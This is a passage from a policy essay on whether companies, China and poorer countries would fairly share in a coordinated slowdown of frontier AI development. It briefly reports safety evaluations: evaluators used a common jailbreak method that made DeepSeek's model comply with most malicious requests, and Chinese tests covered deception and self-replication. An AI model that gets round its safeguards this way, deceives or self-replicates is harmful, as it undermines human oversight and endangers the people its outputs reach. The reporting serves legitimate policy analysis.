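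| Joined when others mended the term | Nobody mended it | Not yet tested |
| Held the same view in another position | Doubtful | It has always been behind |

Kaplan's statement didn't identify which measures went too far. If copyright or paperwork was the problem, Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. In Meta's favor, it had published a framework in February 2025 under which it would not release models it judged too dangerous. The Accord can count as a late counterproposal, but it has no penalties and requires less detail than the code, so it is weak evidence that Meta would accept demanding terms set by others.

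Meta's support for openness has changed with its interests. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models were good for the world, and pointed out that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, didn't make its money by selling access to models. But Meta's license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice its largest rivals, to ask for permission. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He may have recognized that stronger models are more dangerous, but by then Meta was also spending heavily to catch up and had more to lose by giving its work away.

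Cohere has a better case, because Gomez said plainly what he objected to and his company had accepted other limits before. It adopted the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023. In an interview with Axios (2023), Gomez welcomed early regulation but also argued that companies selling to businesses need different rules from those selling to consumers, which would suit Cohere. The company's signature on the European code is stronger evidence in its favor, because independent experts wrote that code and small developers could comment on it, a procedure similar to the one Gomez now asks for.

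But the code doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and its most demanding chapter may not have applied to any of Cohere's models. Cohere has therefore never had to choose between a fair process and its chance of catching up. The leading developers could find out which it would choose by asking it to help write a limit on the pace of development that would bind Cohere too.

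## China and its developers

Cohere mainly objects to who would write the rules for pacing. China's government has a more concrete objection. Amodei wants China to join a worldwide slowdown, but in the same essay he asks the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

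People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that curbs on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a wider lead would allow a longer slowdown. To Beijing, he seems to want China to slow down voluntarily and the United States to slow it down anyway. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

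### Official replies and other Chinese views

On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He added that all parties should promote AI's open and inclusive development. In the remarks carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo didn't mention chips or say whether China would slow down on other terms. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) still treats the reply as a rejection of slowing down, which seems reasonable.

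It is less clear that the commerce ministry replied to Amodei at all. Stan quotes it as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". But the ministry had said almost the same thing on 9 September, three days before the essay, while denying American accusations about distillation. That statement, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), is more informative than Guo's. The ministry offered the United States professional talks on AI risks on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

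The harshest reply came from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper whose editorials don't commit the government to anything. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), thought the real aim was to curb China's AI. The newspaper had already made its general case in July, when *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) complained that people in Washington think of advanced AI as a kind of nuclear weapon and so see any other country's progress as their own loss.

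The paper also interviewed three experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, says an AI company becomes more valuable once people regard it as "strategic infrastructure". Both describe a motive, but Amodei could have it and still be right about the danger. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objects to the terms because he finds it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

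Other Chinese scientists favor strict limits. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the aim of Amodei's waiting period.

None of these people speaks for a Chinese developer, and neither does Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose personal blog post went viral in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expects AI to match him at his specialty within a year, but sees no point in slowing down because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. An enforceable limit on everyone would address his worry about other companies continuing, which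 is an ordinary collective action problem, but not his distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether the terms are mutual

Behind these replies is an argument about fairness, which one can set out in four steps:

1. A country owes restraint in return for other countries' restraint, and in roughly the same measure.
2. When the United States keeps chips from China, it limits what Chinese developers can build, but not what American developers can build.
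3. In a joint slowdown with the chip controls still in place, American developers would therefore face one limit and Chinese developers two.
4. So China doesn't owe the restraint that Amodei asks for.

The first step is Hart's mutuality of restrictions. The second is mostly right. Nvidia makes a real sacrifice by giving up sales to China, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't share that sacrifice, and Nvidia's lost sales may make it easier for them to buy chips.

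The third step needs some qualification, because Chinese developers would be short of chips even without the controls. Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, attributes the shortage partly to limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The controls still matter. In the earlier example of a slowdown with chip denial, the laggard gave up 84 points and the leader gave up 60.

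The fourth step claims too much. On Simmons's view, a party given an unfair burden is excused only from the excess. Suppose the controls will delay Chinese developers by four months over the next year, and everyone agrees that each country should accept a delay of six. China could ask to have the four months counted and offer two more. The United States might reply that delaying a follower reduces the risk less than delaying the leader, who reaches dangerous capabilities first. If the United States counted only half of the four months, China would owe four more. China owes something on either calculation, so the argument supports a counteroffer better than a refusal.

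### The leaders' answers

Defenders can say that the controls have nothing to do with pacing. The United States imposed the main ones in October 2022, long before the leading companies proposed to slow down, and said that it wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance. Countries can also restrict each other's technology and still make agreements. The United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom from about 1950 to 1994, yet Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missiles.

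This answer directly addresses the Chinese argument by denying that the second limit is part of the bargain. If the controls are outside the bargain, they resemble the richer school's advantage in Tosi's basketball game, which doesn't make the game unfair. Anthropic's record also suggests that it didn't invent the security case to suit pacing. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company before the Senate in December 2025 that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. By then, Anthropic had stopped serving companies under Chinese majority ownership anywhere in the world, and Amodei had publicly defended export controls.

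But Chhabra's point weakens the comparison with CoCom. By 1972 the Soviet Union had built a missile force to rival America's, so the embargo didn't determine which side led in the weapons the agreement covered. Chips, by contrast, largely determine how fast a country can develop AI, which is what pacing would limit.

Amodei also links the two subjects. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he listed controls on chip exports among the ways to slow AI worldwide. The security answer therefore works for a government that would keep the same controls whether or not anyone slowed down, but much less well for someone who counts them as a means of slowing down.

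American policy has also been less strict than the security argument implies. An analysis from Fudan University describes a shift from blanket restrictions toward case-by-case approval, and cites a report that the US Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200. The concession is limited, since the H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip. Still, if Washington can approve such sales for money, it is hard to see why it couldn't approve them in return for restraint.

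There is also a safety argument for the controls. Anthropic (2026) argued in May that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". If a longer lead lets the leaders work more carefully, China's citizens would be safer too. But this shows only that China might benefit, which is just one of the conditions for fair play. China would also bear part of the burden of producing that benefit without having agreed to it.

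Critics also doubt the benefit. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of taking its beliefs about China on faith. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" consists of, since one country may have the best model and the other the most robots. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan while it thinks it still can.

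Unfair terms are still unfair even if, as others argue, China wouldn't slow down on any terms. The evidence that it wouldn't is also thin. Singer thinks Beijing's reaction probably reflects geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* describes a Chinese strategy of spreading good-enough AI through factories and clinics while American companies try for a breakthrough. If that is right, a ceiling on the most advanced models might set China back less than the United States. Still, because China may be unwilling to slow down, Washington has good reason not to lift the controls first and ask for restraint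 afterwards.

Verification is harder to classify. If China could break an agreement secretly and the United States couldn't, limits that were equal on paper would bind only the Americans. China has no free press or independent courts to help expose a secret project, so this worry is as much about whether limits bind both sides as the Chinese complaint is. It could justify stricter inspection in China, or a delay until inspectors have better methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold chips, although a developer with fewer chips is easier to monitor. American companies aren't very transparent either, and China would presumably want to inspect their data centers too. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and don't yet know what is technically possible.

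### What China proposes and what it regulates

China had objected to technological exclusion well before Amodei's essay. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also called for AI to remain under human control. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

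In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China planned to base in Shanghai. Its main aims were to share technology, bring countries' rules closer together and help poorer countries use AI. A body of this kind might give laggards a say in setting limits. But the organization would not slow anyone's research, so we can't infer from the proposal what limit China would accept. Because China would found and host it, other countries could also come to share the laggards' complaint about who writes the rules.

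China restricts the domestic release of AI more than the American government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an official filing. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy.

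Much of this is censorship, which doesn't prevent a catastrophe, though a government that can block a chatbot for its politics could also block one that helps people build weapons. The 2023 rules exempt research and development on AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so, like the American state laws, they allow a developer to train its next model as fast as it can.

Officials have started to discuss more serious dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to make weapons, but it is voluntary. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese officials use "security" to include the security of Communist Party rule, so more attention to security doesn't necessarily mean more attention to the dangers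 that worry Amodei.

### What Chinese developers promise and test

In May 2024 Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments had arranged at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. They also promised to publish those limits by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments to test their models for dangerous behavior, protect them and study advanced risks. These don't require the companies to stop at any particular level of danger.

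The most detailed Chinese testing has come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red, but some were in yellow, where the institute recommends stronger safeguards. The models are now old, but the report is still evidence that Chinese researchers study the same dangers as their American counterparts and are willing to publish what they find.

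The company disclosed some safety results in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated its service as safer than the model alone, because a separate system screens risky conversations. It also acknowledged that people could remove an open model's safeguards with further training.

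Two weeks later the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests. When its evaluators used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it had an interest in the result. But the large difference is consistent with DeepSeek's own account. The evaluators ran downloaded copies of the model, which don't include the screening system that protects DeepSeek's service.

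The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for AI safety, gave failing grades to both DeepSeek and Zhipu in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic. The index relies heavily on voluntary disclosure, which is more customary among Western companies, so it probably exaggerates how much the companies' practices differ. Even allowing for this, the Chinese developers had published much less than the leading American ones about when they would stop.

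### Open weights and the House chairs' report

Chinese developers usually release models that American companies would keep to themselves. Enodo Economics calls this a "central competitive weapon" and gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples. Some Chinese scholars are as frank about the aim. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di, a Renmin University professor who often talks to officials, urges China to win markets in third countries by selling as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary".

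Releasing models openly gives other lagging developers something valuable, but it isn't a form of restraint. The developer gives up income and control over its model, while other people bear the risk that someone misuses a copy. China may not stay open, either. Hsu's *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some models. Such a restriction could reduce misuse, or it could just protect China's technology from rivals.

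Americans are among the main users of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report on American companies' use of these models, which the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and they choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

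Dependence on a rival's technology is a reasonable concern, but the remedies would do little to slow AI development. The bans would protect particular users while Chinese developers continued as before, and new American open models would add competitors to the race. The report also makes it harder to describe China as only benefiting from other countries' work. American companies have built products on models that Chinese developers paid to train and then gave away, and the commerce ministry says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. None of this fulfills any obligation China may have to show restraint, but it does mean that each country benefits from the other's AI development.

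### The talks between Trump and Xi

Amodei can propose a bargain with China, but only governments can agree to it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, he again called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

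Accounts of the Trump-Xi summit differ slightly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports an agreement to create the channel. Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that the two governments would continue a dialogue and only discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

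As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other fears he considers hoaxes, and ruled out working with China. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he still rejected cooperation after announcing the White House Accord.

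The two leaders met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. There Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump's position had softened a little. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports him saying that he and Xi had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks.

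Trump refuses because he wants to keep the lead and thinks that cooperation would endanger it, which is the motive that laggards suspect leaders of having. Hart's obligation is owed to the particular people who have held back. Anthropic has held back a little, but it can't lift the chip controls. The American government, which can lift them, has refused to restrain its developers, so it is in a poor position to accuse China of free-riding, whatever Anthropic may say.

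Xi's appeals for "human control" and cooperation are not strong evidence of the opposite. Almost any government could accept the phrase "human control", and a country that is behind might gain access to the leader's methods by cooperating. An offer to admit inspectors would be much stronger evidence.

### Five tests for Beijing and DeepSeek

The tests from the ozone, nuclear and virus disputes only partly show whether China's government and DeepSeek are free-riding or objecting fairly, mostly because nobody has yet offered them better terms.

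| Test | Chinese government | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Named the unfair term | Yes | Not in response to pacing |
| Proposed acceptable terms | Talks, but no limit | No |
| Kept the undisputed rules | Partly | Partly |
| Joined when others mended the term | Nobody mended it | Nobody mended it |
| Held the same view in another position | Doubtful | Yes on sharing models, untested on restraint |

The Chinese government has made the same complaint about exclusion since at least 2023, so it didn't invent the complaint to avoid slowing down. It hasn't said, even roughly, how much it would slow down if it could buy chips freely. It has rules for releasing AI and has endorsed human control of AI, but it hasn't turned that principle into a limit on training, which it could do without American permission.

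China's consistency is doubtful because it uses similar controls in industries where it leads. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronic parts, citing national security. In June 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticized Washington for demanding that Anthropic cut off foreign users of its best models. If Beijing now limits foreign access to Chinese models, the same criticism will apply to it.

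Washington didn't ask China for restraint in return for the sale of H200 chips, so the sale didn't test whether China would join an agreement once others fixed the term it objects to. To test that, the United States could offer a fixed number of chips each year, for data centers that inspectors may enter, in return for a limit on training that both countries keep. It would stop deliveries if China broke the limit. China joined the Montreal Protocol once the other parties had met its main complaint, so there is some reason to think it might accept. If it refused, the claim that it won't slow down on any terms would be much stronger.

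DeepSeek is harder to judge because it has said little. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His remark does not show what the company would do if the ban were lifted. Liu Shengyu's distrust of Anthropic is a personal view, not a company position. A Chinese company probably also has little freedom to accept a foreign proposal before its government does, so its silence is weaker evidence than silence from Cohere or Meta would be.

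DeepSeek has a mixed record on the rules it doesn't dispute. It signed the 2024 commitments and published some safety results, but it also released models knowing that others could remove their safeguards. Its record is best on how it treats developers who are behind it. It released R1 under a license that lets anyone use the model commercially and distill it, which is more than the leading American companies allow. The license is good evidence that DeepSeek believes in sharing AI, but not that it would delay a release for safety. A simple way to find out would be to ask it to test its next model on its own servers for a few months before releasing the weights.

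## Countries without frontier developers

China can bargain over restraint because it has frontier developers to slow down. Most countries have none. Diplomats often group them as "the Global South", a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but their circumstances differ greatly. Some build their own models, most mainly use models from elsewhere, and a few could host data centers for developers that want to escape limits.

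### Builders, users and hosts

India, Brazil and the Gulf states are building their own AI models. India's government chose a start-up called Sarvam in 2025 to develop a national language model, and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi has released open-weight models since 2023. These countries are much further behind the frontier than China. A limit set at the frontier would not affect them this year, because none of their models comes near it, but it would remove their option of getting there later. They could free-ride by catching up while others wait, but they are too far behind to gain much from that yet.

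Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh mainly use models developed elsewhere. They have no large training runs to postpone, so it makes little sense to ask them to hold back. If the leading developers slow down, the next model reaches Kenya later whether or not it has signed an agreement. These countries can't free-ride, because they get both the benefit and the burden of restraint without having any choice. They can still help in small ways, by reporting incidents, prosecuting misuse or refusing to buy from developers that ignore the rules.

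A country that hosts developers trying to avoid limits elsewhere could do much more damage. Shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia partly because taxes and labor rules are lighter there, and a country with cheap electricity could similarly offer AI developers lighter rules. Developers would have no special reason to pay for such a refuge if no country limited training, but each country that adopts a limit makes the remaining refuges more valuable, so the temptation to become a host is greatest for the last country to join.

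No country yet sells developers a way to escape limits on the speed of AI development, because no such limits exist. But developers have already crossed borders to get around other rules. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on Nvidia chips in a data center there.

A host would need chips, which gives the leaders more power over hosts than over China. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), at each of several steps in the chip supply chain, one company holds at least 80 percent of the world market. Besides Nvidia, these companies include Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs.

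### Voice

Governments without frontier developers complain mainly about voice, access and delay. The usual evidence on voice comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report in which a UN advisory body checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

According to slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, a country counted as part of an AI governance initiative only if it had signed up itself. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union wasn't enough. The 118 countries that had joined no initiative included nine of the top 60 AI nations. Of the 68 that had joined some but not all, 44 had joined only one or two.

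The figure of seven exaggerates how exclusive the initiatives were, because one of them was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and no other country could have joined it. The count also leaves out a UNESCO recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every government supported. But it is still serious that 118 countries joined none of the seven initiatives. These included the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and its successor in Seoul, in which governments began to discuss what to do about the most dangerous models.

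The UN has since opened its work on AI governance to all countries. It set up a scientific panel with 40 members from all its regions and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which nearly 170 states attended in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a private discussion in which several participants called Geneva the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

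The new bodies are weak, however. The panel's co-chairs decline to recommend policies, and the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. The United States wants the process to remain non-binding. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the Security Council's first meeting on frontier AI risks, on 23 September, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

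So Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, had good reason to object at the same meeting that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). These countries do want to take part. In that week's speeches to the General Assembly, 128 delegations brought up AI, while five had done so four years earlier.

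Giving these countries a say might not produce more restraint. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! found that universal access to AI was the only theme that recurred across the speeches, and that they contained little about how to keep AI from endangering peace. In their July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of the BRICS countries also asked for wider access to the technology, and they placed the UN at the center of governance. The signatories included countries that build AI, such as China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, as well as users such as Ethiopia.

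A leader that wants a speed limit on AI development may conclude that it would do better if countries without frontier developers had no vote. Its fear of being outvoted is reasonable, but that doesn't resolve those countries' complaint. If most of the world would vote against a limit, its supporters need better arguments or better terms.

### Access

According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 percent. All other countries, including those of Europe, shared the remaining 10 percent. These countries have almost four-fifths of the world's people, so the United States had about 140 times as much of this computing power per person as they did.

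A student in Lagos can use a model that runs in Virginia, but the location of the chips largely determines who can cut her off. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip supplies, want assurances about access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Their worry grew after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Essam Sharaf, a former Egyptian prime minister, said in Cairo that he expects AI to make poorer countries more dependent on foreign software, data and computing power (Global Times, *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities*, 2026).

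This complaint is mostly not about restraint, because the gap would exist even if everyone raced. A cap on the largest training runs might narrow the gap, but other safety measures could widen it. The UN panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. A government that admits only trusted customers may choose them by nationality, and could easily treat an Indian hospital as a greater risk than an American advertising agency. The complaint about access is strongest against such rules.

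### What delay would cost

Some leaders from poorer countries also fear that rules will come before they have gained anything from AI. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." He was talking about regulation in general, but his point also applies to pacing.

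According to the World Bank, as cited by Dunya News, AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Dunya News also cites a more modest estimate from the International Monetary Fund, that AI could enlarge Sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over ten years. If this gain built up evenly and a slowdown postponed all of it by a year, the region would lose about 0.4 percent of its output each year. For an economy of roughly $2 trillion, that is $8 billion a year, or about $6 per person.

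This is probably too high, because slower progress at the frontier need not delay everything else. The UN panel traces a path from the technology to access, adoption, spread and economic results. A limit on training mainly affects the first step, and poorer countries often get stuck at a later one. The Indian historian Vijay Prashad points out that some Kenyans have no electricity to charge a phone, let alone use AI, according to 中国新闻网's *学者谈人工智能普惠发展* (2026). Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, likewise thinks that heavily indebted governments should focus on helping businesses adopt AI.

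In health care, for example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A cap on frontier training would not have stopped this screening, which worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified.

New medicines are a harder case, since stronger models might discover them sooner. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Suppose that advanced AI would produce a treatment that halves that number, and that a year's slowdown delays the treatment by a year. An extra 300,000 people would then die. To save as many people in expectation, the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by 0.03 percentage points. If delays to treatments for other diseases made the number of extra deaths ten times as high,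 the slowdown would have to reduce the chance by 0.3 points.

Anyone who accepts the leaders' view of the danger will think that a year's delay, if used well, could lower the risk of catastrophe. Everyone would benefit from the lower risk, but African families would suffer most of the extra deaths from malaria. This unequal burden is a strong reason to exempt specialized medical AI from limits, and to compensate the countries that wait longest for the harm that remains.

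### Why poorer countries might want limits

Other people from these regions stress the danger. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, and his colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that its risks also concern poorer countries. The UN panel also considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse, because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local crimes, such as a scam in an East African language that targets mobile money accounts.

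Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, thinks humanity will not get AI's promised gains if the world stays on its present course, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If she is right, the estimates of benefits lost to delay include gains that the race would never have delivered. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July that governments and their citizens will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules, according to a United Nations transcript.

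None of these people has endorsed a particular plan for pacing, and a pace that suits the leaders may not suit everyone else. Suppose a new model can break into hospital computers, and rich countries need six months to repair theirs while poor countries need 24. If the developer waits six months before releasing the model, hospitals in rich countries are safe from the day of release, but those in poor countries are exposed for another 18 months. The delay helps poor countries too, but they need a longer one or help with the repairs. Decision-makers will probably overlook that need unless poor countries are included in the process.

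### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Guterres has compared the debate over AI to the one over climate change, in which poorer countries won recognition that they should do less. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities". All must protect the climate, but rich countries must go first because they did more of the damage and have more money and technology. Philosophers usually defend such a division by asking who created the danger, who profits from it and who can pay. For AI, the answers aren't always the same countries, as this rough classification shows.

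| Country | Created the danger | Profits from AI | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most | Most | Yes |
| China | Much | Much | Yes |
| Netherlands | Indirectly, through ASML | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Little | Somewhat | Yes |
| India | Little | Somewhat | Partly |
| Kenya | Hardly at all | Little | Hardly |

American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones produced 35, and everyone else produced 13. But counting models is a poorer way to assign blame than counting tons of carbon dioxide, because most of the models did no serious harm. A better argument for the leaders' responsibility is that their discoveries spread, so their race enables many others to build something dangerous sooner.

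The division between developed and developing countries doesn't fit AI well. China counts as a developing country under the 1992 climate convention and joins the Group of 77, an alliance of developing states, in statements at the UN. On AI, however, it belongs in the same group as the United States. The Gulf states did little to create the danger from AI but could easily help pay to reduce it.

The principle fails if it means that latecomers may take the same risks the leaders took. A small country's emissions add only a little to global warming, so the rest of the world can allow it some extra years of burning coal, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small country builds it. If three developers work above a dangerous level, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 6 percent a year. If ten latecomers join them at the same level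 of risk, the total rises to about 23 percent.

A latecomer might be safer than the pioneers were if it can use everything they learned. That is a reason to share safety research with it and to judge its model by the results, but not to hold it to a weaker standard.

Countries can fairly divide the cost unequally while all keeping to the same ceiling. Those that created the danger, profit from it and can afford to pay could fund inspections and compensate the others. India could still build freely up to the ceiling, which gives it a lot of room to grow. It would lose only the chance to exceed a limit that also applies to the United States.

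### Proposals to share the benefits

Poorer countries could get access to models, computing power or money in return for accepting a ceiling, and they have asked for all three. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy aims to build skills and attract investment as well as reduce risks, and in April 2025 African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

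Access to models would be the cheapest to provide, because the models already exist. Developers could offer free or discounted use to clinics, schools and local software companies. This access would also be the easiest to take away. Releasing the weights openly would prevent that, but nobody could then recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Software customers sometimes have a neutral party hold a product's source code in case the seller fails them. As a compromise, an international body could similarly hold the weights of older models and release them to governments that lose access. This would never cover frontier models, because the models would have to be safe enough to release, but an older model may be enough for a rural clinic.

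Computing power would give countries without frontier developers more independence. Chatham House recommends that groups of countries pool their computing power, and points to Brazil's plan to support 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An "AI factory" initiative in Africa develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies.

At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an Nvidia H100, giving a country 1,000 of these chips would cost about $17.5 million a year, and doing so for all 118 countries in the UN's count would cost about $2 billion a year. One such cluster would need eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so it could do plenty of useful work without much risk of producing a frontier model through computing power alone. But it could finish a run of 10²⁵ in about ten months, and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that developers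 with good algorithms can achieve a great deal with runs between those two sizes. Donors would therefore have a fair case for inspecting the larger clusters.

Money is the most flexible option. Guterres wants a Global Fund on AI to raise $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing. If a one-year slowdown really cost Sub-Saharan Africa $8 billion a year, the whole fund would cover less than half of that region's loss for one year. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the fund may leave countries more dependent on the dominant companies if those companies contribute their own models, training and computing power. Cash that recipients could spend with any supplier would reduce this problem, though most of it might still go to the same few companies.

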